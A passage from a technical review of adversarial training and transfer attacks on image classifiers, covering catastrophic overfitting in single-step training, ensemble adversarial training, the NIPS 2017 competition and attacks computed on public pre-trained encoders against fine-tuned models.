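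They also ran the 2017 recipe ten times on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, compared with 86.21% and 0.75 points for their own recipe. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported may therefore be weak evidence about randomised training in general.

In the failed runs, the network became fairly robust and then suddenly lost its resistance to PGD but not to FGSM, as Pan's CIFAR-10 network did. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The end state fits the description of the degenerate minimum, but it was new to learn that the collapse followed a period of robustness, which meant that a trainer could stop before it. For FGSM from the unaltered photo, early stopping preserved 38.86% robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

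Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, connected the collapse to curvature. They measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Within one epoch of training a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

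Tramèr and colleagues derived the degenerate minimum for highly flexible networks, but less flexible networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

It was less clear why a random start helps in training. Wong and colleagues credited the variety it adds, since the older methods change every pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε and the network may learn to resist only those values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel in PGD training to exactly −ε or +ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so that kind of variety was not essential. They argued that starting at random and then clipping makes the perturbation shorter on average, and that the gradient approximates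 the loss better over a shorter distance. The recommended recipe at 8/255 gives perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. When they trained with that shorter step and no randomness, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the randomised method (both with early stopping).

On this account, the random start only delays the failure until the perturbation budget is larger. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest budget at which training worked on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences between gradients at nearby inputs. It prevented collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

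Budget size probably matters on ImageNet as well. Wong and colleagues obtained 43.43% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255, whereas the 2016 experiment used budgets of up to 16/256. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, the randomised version collapsed after three epochs and the plain version did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

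### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still describe the collapse in different ways. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. In Zhao and colleagues' account, the network overfits to the training perturbation, which acts like the hidden trigger in a backdoor attack.

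In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) emphasize the fixed step size. After a collapse at a training budget of 8/255, their network still did well on FGSM examples at 6/255 but badly at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and avoid it by varying the step size with the curvature of the loss. A similar problem had earlier led Kurakin and colleagues to draw each budget at random.

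Researchers can also detect the collapse shortly before it happens. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that produced an adversarial example with the gradient at the finished example, both of which training computes anyway. In one run, the two gradients began to agree less about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan compared the direction of the training attack with that of PGD and saw the cosine decline from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness fell, which a check once per epoch would miss.

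The remedies used to be hard to compare because each paper used its own network and training schedule. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, re-ran more than twenty methods under equal conditions, with three random seeds each. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. LIET, a 2025 single-step method that removes label information during training, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

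A method that did well on one dataset could do poorly on another. The single-step method NuAT scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10, the best among the fast methods, but 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with weight averaging scored 26.90%.

Pan's own method, from November 2026, resets the weights to a running average of recent weights whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. It averaged 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, in about half the time of PGD training. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, although Pan calculates that such a small sample is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. In another case, a collapsed network still scored well on the held-out images, so the check can miss a failure.

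Single-step training can therefore match PGD training on small images at 8/255, but only with safeguards that the 2016 method lacked. A network pre-trained on single-step examples may have no robustness to pass on to the fine-tuned model. Robustness could also collapse during adversarial fine-tuning if developers use a single-step attack at that stage.

### When defended networks produce stronger attacks

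In the 2017 experiments, defended networks mostly produced weaker transfer attacks than ordinary ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported the opposite in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025). They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. To measure transfer, they computed adversarial examples on four small architectures and tried them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images, where lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

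| Network used to compute the examples | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Gradient masking is a natural explanation for the difference between the 2017 and 2025 results. If this explanation is right, the 2025 networks should have informative gradients, and an attack that bypasses the masking in the 2016 network should produce examples that transfer well.

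The evidence on the 2025 networks is consistent with this. Awad and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch four times and carries the perturbation over between repetitions, so that it builds up over several steps. Their training budget was only 2/255, at which even plain FGSM training had not collapsed on ImageNet. Accuracy under 20-step PGD also fell steadily as the attack budget grew. DenseNet121 went from 63.5% on clean images to 48.0% at 1/255, 33.3% at 2/255 and 8.1% at 5/255.

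A comparison of two attacks also gives no sign that the gradients were misleading. For the transfer test, Awad and colleagues used momentum integrated gradients (MIG), an iterated attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photo. MIG therefore depends less than PGD on the gradient at the photo itself, and masking there should have given it an advantage. But at 5/255, all 36 adversarially trained networks were more accurate under MIG than under PGD. The comparison is rough, because the MIG test used fewer images and a simplified version of the attack, and Awad and colleagues did not measure masking directly.

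The second prediction fails. Tramèr and colleagues had also measured how well examples transfer when the attack starts with a random step. The error rates below are for examples computed on the two versions of Inception v3.

| Source | Attack | Error of the source itself | Error of ordinary Inception v4 | Error of ordinary Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | Step-LL | 69.6% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
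| Ordinary Inception v3 | R+Step-LL | 80.0% | 37.2% | 35.7% |
| Defended Inception v3 | Step-LL | 26.6% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| Defended Inception v3 | R+Step-LL | 64.8% | 23.2% | 23.0% |

The defended network's own error rate shows that the random step avoided much of the masking. But the resulting examples transferred less well than those made without it. Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 23.0% of them, hardly more than the 19.6% of clean images it got wrong. For examples made on the ordinary network, adding the random step reduced the error rate by only about two points, so the step alone does not explain the drop. Most of the harmful changes found by the better attack must have been specific to the defended network.

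Masking therefore explains why the 2016 network looked robust to its own single-step examples, but it cannot fully explain why those examples transferred poorly. The features the networks had learned probably matter too. Awad and colleagues argue that properly robust networks rely on features that other networks also use. Damage to these shared features would carry over to other networks. Their maps of which pixels influence the answer show a robust network responding to the head, body and legs of an ostrich, and an ordinary one responding to feather texture and background. The maps cover only a few examples, so this evidence is suggestive at best. A network in the degenerate minimum can satisfy its training objective without learning shared features, which would fit the 2017 results.

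The two studies also used different attacks. Tramèr and colleagues measured transfer with single-step attacks, including Step-LL, whereas the other study used MIG, which takes many steps with momentum and was designed to transfer between architectures. Each study used the same attack on ordinary and defended sources, so the choice of attack can explain the reversal only if MIG gains more from a defended source than Step-LL does. Running MIG on the 2016 network and Step-LL on the 2025 networks would show whether it does.

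## Ensemble adversarial training and how it held up

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to keep a network from lowering its loss by weakening the attacks generated from it. Most of the adversarial examples it trains on come from other networks, whose weights stay fixed.

### How the method works

Ensemble adversarial training starts with n − 1 networks that have already learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photos. As in the 2016 method, each training step replaces half of the clean images in a batch with Step-LL examples. Unlike that method, it picks a source at random for each batch, either the network under training or one of the n − 1 fixed networks, and computes the examples on that source. Only the weights of the network under training change.

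Averaged over many steps, the adversarial half of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(L\big(\theta,\, x_{adv}(\theta),\, y\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} L\big(\theta,\, x_{adv}^{(j)},\, y\big)\right)$$

where x_adv(θ) comes from the network under training and x_adv⁽ʲ⁾ from fixed network j. The images in the sum do not depend on θ, so the only way to lower their loss is to classify them better. The first term still leaves room for the degenerate minimum.

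The method can take less computation per batch than ordinary adversarial training. The fixed networks' gradients never change, so a developer can compute them once for the whole training set, and then only one batch in n needs a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues did not precompute the gradients, and had to halve the batch size to 16 images to fit all the networks in memory. Their Inception v3 networks also needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 method.

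The terms "pre-trained" and "ensemble" are easy to misread here. The pre-trained networks are fixed and only supply attacks. The new network starts from random weights instead of theirs, so the method involves no fine-tuning. "Ensemble" refers to the set of attack sources, and the result is a single classifier. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) mistakenly describes one of the resulting classifiers as an ensemble of three Inception v3 networks.

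### What the generalisation bound guarantees

A network that resists attacks from a few fixed sources might still fail against a new one. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then face another. Let A₁, …, A_k be the distributions of labelled adversarial images from the k fixed sources, and A* the distribution that a future attacker will produce. For simplicity, the theorem assumes training only on images from the fixed sources, N in total. With probability at least 1 − η,

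$$\sup_{f\in F}\left|\hat{R}(f, A_{train}) - R(f, A^{*})\right| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}_F(A_{train}, A^{*}) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N(F) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here F is the set of networks that training could produce. R̂ is the average loss on the training attacks and R the expected loss on the future attack. The last two terms shrink as N grows. (𝔑_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily networks in F can fit random noise.) The first term, the discrepancy, does not shrink:

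$$\mathrm{disc}_F(A_{train}, A^{*}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sup_{f_1, f_2\in F}\Big|\Pr_{A_i}[f_1(x)=f_2(x)] - \Pr_{A^{*}}[f_1(x)=f_2(x)]\Big|$$

The discrepancy is small only if every pair of networks in F agrees about as often on the future attacker's images as on the training images. Suppose there is one source, and some pair of networks agrees on 95% of its images but on only 60% of the future attacker's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.35. If the loss is the error rate, a network with 10% error on the training attacks could have 45% error on the future attack without violating the bound.

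The future attack must not differ much from the training attacks. It may exceed the perturbation budget, provided that the discrepancy stays small. But F contains very flexible networks, and some pair may agree on nearly all the training images and disagree on nearly all the new ones, which would make the discrepancy close to 1 and the bound useless. Tramèr and colleagues do not estimate the discrepancy for ImageNet and turn to experiments instead.

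The bound does not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning either. It holds for every network in F, including a fine-tuned network of the same architecture, but it only limits that network's loss on future attacks relative to its own loss on the training attacks. Ensemble training made the loss on the training attacks small for the original weights, and it may be large after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning introduces new labels, the theorem no longer applies, because its adversarial images have ImageNet labels and the network's new head chooses from a different set.

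### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks with the method. Two were Inception v3 networks, which later papers call ens3 and ens4. The numbers include the network being trained, so ens3 had two fixed sources and ens4 had three.

For the transfer test, they used five algorithms: Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD. They ran each on three networks that were not used in training (Inception v4 and two ResNets) and on all three at once, for a total of 20 attacks. The table gives top-1 error rates at ε = 16/256, and the last column gives the rate for the most damaging of the 20.

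| Network | Fixed sources in training | Clean images | Its own Step-LL examples | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | – | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, 2016 method | None | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ens3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ens4 | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50, Inception ResNet v2 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
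| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | – | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, 2016 method | None | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training with three fixed sources lowered Inception v3's worst transfer error from 40.8% to 33.4%. The attack added 9.2 points to the network's error on clean images, down from 18.8 points without the fixed sources. But error on the network's own Step-LL examples rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, because only a quarter of the adversarial batches now came from the network itself. Adding the third source accounted for 13.3 points of that rise and reduced transfer error by only 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the method works mainly by separating the attacks from the network being trained, and that variety among the sources matters much less.

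None of the three networks resisted iterated white-box attacks. Their error rates under Iter-LL were close to those of the 2016 network.

Gradient masking decreased, though. The average Step-LL loss was 13% of the iterated attack's loss on ens3 and 18% on ens4, compared with 7% for the 2016 network and 19% for an ordinary one. The gradients had become more useful for finding harmful changes, and an attacker with the weights could still find many.

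On MNIST, the benefit depended on the architecture. With a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, three fixed sources halved the worst transfer error of one small network, from 29.3% to 14.5%. For another architecture, a single fixed source raised this error from 32.5% to 38.6%.

In *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) re-ran the method on small images with two fixed sources. They computed the transferred examples on a network they had not used in training. The table gives accuracy.

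| Dataset and budget | Training | Own FGSM examples | Own PGD examples | Transferred PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 (0–1 scale) | Single-step | 88.8% | 7.4% | 80.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 (0–1 scale) | Ensemble | 89.0% | 4.3% | 81.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 (0–1 scale) | PGD | 78.7% | 76.5% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Single-step | 52.4% | 49.5% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Ensemble | 46.7% | 43.5% | 80.1% |
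| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | PGD | 55.1% | 53.0% | 80.0% |

Here ensemble training made little difference against transfer attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the ensemble-trained network still had 89.0% accuracy under FGSM but 4.3% under PGD, a pattern typical of gradient masking. Training still included the network's own single-step examples, which may have been enough to cause this pattern. PGD training was about as good or better against transferred examples and much better against white-box PGD, but it required more computation.

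### Cascade adversarial training

The fixed sources in ensemble training are ordinary networks, and their examples come from a single-step attack. Na and colleagues instead used iterated examples from a network that was already defended, because they had found that such examples transfer well between networks trained in the same way. In their method, cascade adversarial training, a developer trains one defended network, computes iterated FGSM examples on it for the whole training set, and then trains a second network on those examples together with Step-LL examples computed on the second network itself.

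The second network receives only images from the first, not the weights from its later training. Both networks start from the same early weights because Na and colleagues found that iterated perturbations are more similar when the starting point is the same.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 110-layer networks. Some versions also penalized the distance between a network's features for a clean image and for its adversarial version. The table gives accuracy, with ε on the 0–255 scale. The last column gives accuracy under the iterated attack from the most damaging of seven source networks.

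| Training | Clean | Own FGSM, ε = 16 | Own iterated FGSM, ε = 4 | Worst transfer, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 92.3% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 27.9% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 54.7% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 56.4% |
| Ensemble with penalty | 91.3% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 67.7% |
| Cascade with penalty | 91.5% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 63.9% |

Cascade training did better than ensemble training against the iterated white-box attack, but that attack takes only five steps at ε = 4. Cascade training had no advantage against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the network. Of 100 test images, only 5 needed a change larger than 4 with cascade training, and 6 with ensemble training. With the penalty, these counts rose to 15 and 16.

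The network trained by the 2016 method was most vulnerable to adversarial examples computed on an ensemble-trained network, which left it with 27.9% accuracy. Examples from an ordinary network left it with 70.5%. Na and colleagues suggest that attacks computed on an ensemble-trained network are more general because that network was trained on a wider range of perturbations. Publishing such a network may therefore help people attack other defended models.

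### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results of a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference, a large machine-learning meeting. Teams submitted attacks, which altered images, or defences, which classified them. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on new photos with ImageNet labels. For each batch of 100 photos, they drew a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random. The attacks could not query the defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

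The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 took part as a baseline and came first of 70 in the first development round, with 95.3% against 89.9% for the next defence. The photos were easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released its weights, so other teams could build defences on it and compute attacks with it.

The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong answer and 65 that aimed for a chosen one. Afterwards, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy under the single attack that lowered it most.

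| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoising network in front of four classifiers | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding in front of the released network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Random changes to the image in front of the released network | 87.2% | 53.6% |
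| 56 | The released network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages make the defences look stronger than they were, because many of the attacks were weak. The organisers' own FGSM attack fooled defences only 34.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the winning attack.

The winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explains much of the released network's failure. Its designers computed each example on eight networks at once, including all three ensemble-trained ones. This made it a white-box attack against the released network, which had never resisted iterated white-box attacks.

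Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case than the winner. The comparison is less clear because, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), two of the winner's four classifiers were also ensemble-trained networks. Since the released network alone scored 1.9%, much of the 53.6% must come from the random changes applied before it. The attackers had the network's weights but did not know about those changes, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the defence would resist an attacker who did.

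Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, left ens3 and ens4 out of his sources to see how well his attack transferred. At 16/255, it succeeded on 62.8% of images against ens3, 58.1% against ens4, and 91.7% against an ordinary Inception v4. However, his sources included the released Inception ResNet v2, which was also ensemble-trained. Another competitor, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, used seven ordinary networks as sources, and his attack made ens3 misclassify only 38.1% of images at the same perturbation size. By the standards of 2017, ensemble training gave real protection against attackers who had only ordinary networks.

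### Later attacks on the released networks

This protection did not last. Ens3, ens4 and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 became standard targets for new transfer attacks, most of which modify the winning momentum attack to make it depend less on the source network. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) did this by randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient. Its attack averaged a 73.0% success rate against three top competition defences and three baseline networks, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack.

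*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined several such refinements. Some transform the image or its gradient by randomly resizing the image, blurring the gradient, or averaging gradients over darker copies of the image. Others average gradients from points near the current image. The paper also adds five large trial steps before the attack, so that the momentum starts in a useful direction. The table gives success rates at 16/255 on 1,000 images for attacks that did not use the targets' weights.

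| Source networks | Attack | ens3 | ens4 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Momentum only | 14.5% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Inception v3 | With transformations | 64.1% | 62.1% | 45.2% |
| Inception v3 | With all refinements | 88.0% | 86.5% | 74.9% |
| Four ordinary networks | With transformations | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| Four ordinary networks | With all refinements | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

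The first row roughly agrees with the 2017 results, in which the worst transfer attack added about 10 points to ens3's error. The other rows show how much those results depended on the attacks then available. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM transferred best, that iterated attacks transferred poorly and that combining three sources did not help. By 2022, iterated attacks from four sources succeeded almost every time.

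All three defended networks had trained on examples from ordinary Inception v3, yet new attacks computed on that architecture alone succeeded 75–88% of the time, so an unfamiliar source cannot explain their success. The main change was the algorithm that generated the images. In terms of the bound, the discrepancy between the training attacks and the new ones must have been large, even though the perturbation budget and the type of source network were practically the same.

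The competition's best defences did no better. With four sources and all its refinements, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time against the winning denoiser and 97.7% of the time against random resizing and padding.

Attack success rates reported since then vary as much with the source network as with the attack method. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports 89.5% on ens3, 90.0% on ens4 and 82.5% on the Inception ResNet v2, using two ordinary Inception networks as sources. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) reports 42.3% on ens3 from a single Inception v3 and 75.2% from a single ResNet-50. With the Inception source, its new method improved on the plain momentum attack by 19 points, and switching to the ResNet added another 33.

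Averages over several defences can also be misleading if they include undefended models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) lists two ordinary networks, Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2, among its six "defense models".

In August 2026, Liang and colleagues still counted the three networks among their defended targets, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their attack averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, each warped as if the camera had moved. For adversarial images made using a ResNet-50, this raised the success rate against ConViT, an undefended vision transformer, from 13.7% to 54.3%. Huang's competition entry had already used small random perspective changes in 2017, although Liang and colleagues present such warps as something earlier attacks had overlooked.

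Wang and colleagues' four-source attack, with all refinements, was much less successful against two other adversarially trained networks. It succeeded on 30.9% of the images against a ResNet-101 and 25.2% against a Swin transformer, compared with more than 97% against the ensemble-trained networks. Since the success rate counts every wrong answer, it may also include images that the two networks would have misclassified anyway.

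## Attacks computed on a public pre-trained network against models fine-tuned from it

An attacker who has downloaded a public encoder can use it to attack a downstream model without seeing that model. In this kind of transfer attack, the target is fine-tuned from the source, unlike in the 2016 experiment, where the networks were trained separately. The attacker may not know the downstream model's labels. Unless stated otherwise, the public networks in the following experiments had ordinary pre-training.

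### Moving the features

Without the labels, the attacker can still attack the encoder's features. A common aim is to find the allowed change that moves them furthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\| g(x+\delta) - g(x) \big\|$$

Call the resulting displacement d. If the downstream head is linear, with a weight vector w for each class, then the lead of class a over class b changes by

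$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot d$$

In frozen-feature transfer, the downstream model contains the public encoder unchanged, so the attacker knows d exactly and lacks only the head's weights.

Suppose an image has two features, (2, 1), and the attack moves them to (0.5, 1.5). For a head with w_a − w_b = (1, −1), the correct class leads by 1 before the attack and trails by 1 after it. For another task's head, with a difference of (1, −0.5), a lead of 1.5 becomes a deficit of 0.25. Both heads now misclassify the image, although their labels are unrelated. But for a head with a difference of (0.2, 1), the lead grows from 1.4 to 1.6. A large displacement is likely to cause errors in many tasks, but it can also leave an image well inside its own class, as Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*.

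Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so d is only an estimate of how far the downstream features will move. The estimate should be good if the encoder changed little. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on vision transformers fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It measured the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features inside the public network. The attack fooled the downstream model more often when this similarity was lower, whichever layer it targeted.

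### Targets with and without shared weights

Comparing success rates across papers cannot show whether attacks work better against models fine-tuned from the attacked network, because the rates also vary with the attack and the target. Even between independently trained ImageNet networks, transfer rates ranged from 9% to 59%. Two experiments kept the attack the same and varied the target's starting weights.

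In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) computed FGSM examples on a small network trained on MNIST and tested them on small networks trained on only 74 images from USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The budget was 0.125 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 16/255 of the range. They attacked only images that the target network had classified correctly.

| Starting weights of the USPS network | Accuracy on examples from the MNIST network |
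|---|---|
| Random | Over 80% |
| A third network, from which the MNIST network also started | 70.59% |
| The MNIST network | 17.53% |

The third network had been trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Fine-tuning two networks from the same parent did not always help the attacker. FGSM examples transferred less well, relative to a white-box attack, between two networks for coloured digits that had both started from a network for handwritten digits than between networks trained from scratch. MNIST networks were more vulnerable to examples computed on their parent if the parent had been trained on USPS, which is more similar to MNIST, than if it had been trained on SVHN.

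Fine-tuning seemed to make the networks more robust to white-box attacks. An MNIST network fine-tuned from SVHN was 84.96% accurate on its own FGSM examples, compared with 50.86% for one trained from scratch and attacked at the same budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to extra training data and smaller gradients. But the USPS network did worse on examples computed on the pre-trained network than on its own, so white-box FGSM overstated its robustness. The 2016 ImageNet classifier likewise did worse on examples from other networks. Zhang and colleagues did not try an iterated attack.

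Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, made a similar comparison with ImageNet features. They took an attack that Rezaei and Liu had designed against models with a retrained last layer, and asked whether it also worked after full fine-tuning. The attack picks one feature in the layer below the head and tries to raise it to 1,000 while bringing the others to zero:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\| g(x+\delta) - (1000, 0, \dots, 0) \big\|^2$$

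The distant target of 1,000 gives PGD a direction in which to distort the features, and the attack can work without any feature reaching it. Chin and colleagues computed the examples on a public ResNet-18 and tested them on models for dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack made the model get wrong.

| Training of the downstream model | Clean accuracy, average | Success on dogs | Success on flowers | Success, average |
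|---|---|---|---|---|
| New linear head, frozen encoder | 77.2% | 96.1% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 89.4% | 14.1% | 56.5% |
| Full fine-tuning with a penalty on feature changes | 83.0% | 95.7% | 43.7% | 74.3% |
| Training from random weights | 67.9% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The budget was 0.4 on the 0–1 scale, or 102/255, which allows plainly visible changes. But the networks trained from random weights rarely failed on the same altered images, so the size of the changes alone cannot explain the errors.

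Both experiments support the view that transfer attacks are stronger when the two models share a pre-trained origin, and the second suggests why the attack works much better on some fine-tuned models than on others. Across the five datasets and training methods, the attack succeeded less often when the downstream model's weights or features were further from those of the public network. The dog photos are a subset of ImageNet, so the public features probably needed little adjustment for that task.

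### One perturbation for many images and tasks

The attacks above compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image, including images from a task the attacker knows nothing about. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed one for models that would later undergo fine-tuning. They measured how far each layer's weights moved and found that the lowest layers, which detect edges and textures, changed least. Their attack therefore makes the first layer's output as large as possible on average:

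$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\| g_1(x+\delta) \big\|^2$$

Here g₁ is the output of the first layer and x is an image from the pre-training data. The strongest version also computes this loss on random noise with varying brightness and contrast, to keep the pattern from depending too closely on ImageNet's statistics.

The table gives average error rates over ten downstream tasks at a budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale (about 13/255). The names in brackets are pre-training methods that do not need labels.

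| Public network | Best earlier attack | Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (SimCLRv2) | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLRv2) | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| Vision transformer (MAE) | 77.69% | 95.30% |

These figures, which Ban and Dong call success rates, include images that the models would have misclassified without an attack. For each attack, Ban and Dong also report the best result from four stages of the computation. The averages combine tasks with very different error rates. With the ResNet-101, the error rate was 94.24% on a set of car models but only 14.60% on CIFAR-10.

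Attacking the middle layers caused the most errors on the pre-training task, but attacking the lowest layers caused the most after fine-tuning. The strongest attack on a public network may therefore be a poor choice against models fine-tuned from it. The first layer is not always the best target. Zheng and colleagues found that the features moved most in layers 1–3 of a transformer pre-trained with MAE, in layers 7–9 with DINO, and in layers 11–12 with AugReg, which uses labels. Their attack starts with the first layer and searches later layers if the first layer's features do not move far enough.

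The attack used a separate change for each image, with a budget of 10/255. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on average across three pre-training methods, three ways of fine-tuning and ten datasets. Models were more vulnerable if their developers had kept the public weights frozen and trained only small added modules, as the popular method LoRA does, than if they had fine-tuned all the weights. Chin and colleagues also found higher success rates with frozen encoders.

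Zhou and colleagues assumed an attacker with neither the pre-training data nor the downstream data. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator on stand-in images to produce one perturbation that shifts the features and alters fine texture. They tested 14 pre-training methods on four downstream tasks, with a budget of 10/255. The average success rate ranged across pre-training methods from 61% to 88% for encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 83% for those pre-trained on ImageNet.

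Zhou and colleagues also ran Ban and Dong's attack on six of the ImageNet encoders, using the ten-class photo set STL10 as the downstream task. Its success rate was 25–54%, compared with 53–62% for AdvEncoder. Ban and Dong reported much higher rates for their attack, but on different networks and with a different budget. Zhou and colleagues also appear to count only changed predictions as successes, because some of the attacks they tested scored below the models' error rate on clean images.

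AdvEncoder also worked when the target's encoder was pre-trained on a different dataset or by a different method than the attacker's, so shared weights cannot explain all of its success. Altering fine texture may harm many encoders, even unrelated ones, because networks tend to rely on texture.

These attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets the harder goal of making the model give a specific answer chosen by the attacker, who still has no access to the downstream task.

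### Retraining and other early defences

Zhou and colleagues tried four defences against AdvEncoder. Adding random noise to the images lowered the model's accuracy considerably and did little to stop the attack. The attack also remained effective after full fine-tuning of the encoder and after pruning 10% to 70% of the weights.

The fourth defence was adversarial training of the public encoder on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues report that this weakened the perturbation slightly and that the attack succeeded again with a stronger perturbation. Adversarial training is meant to resist perturbations within a particular budget, so the success of a larger one does not show that the training failed. The training had no effect on a version of AdvEncoder that covers 3% of the image with a visible patch, but the per-pixel budget does not apply to such a patch. An adversarially trained encoder could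 also help the attacker, since Awad and colleagues found that such networks can be better sources of transfer attacks.

Chin and colleagues took a different approach and discarded the shared weights. Their method, Renofeation, starts the downstream model from random weights θ and trains it to imitate the public network's features. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{l} \big\| f_l(x, \theta) - f_l(x, \theta_0) \big\|^2$$

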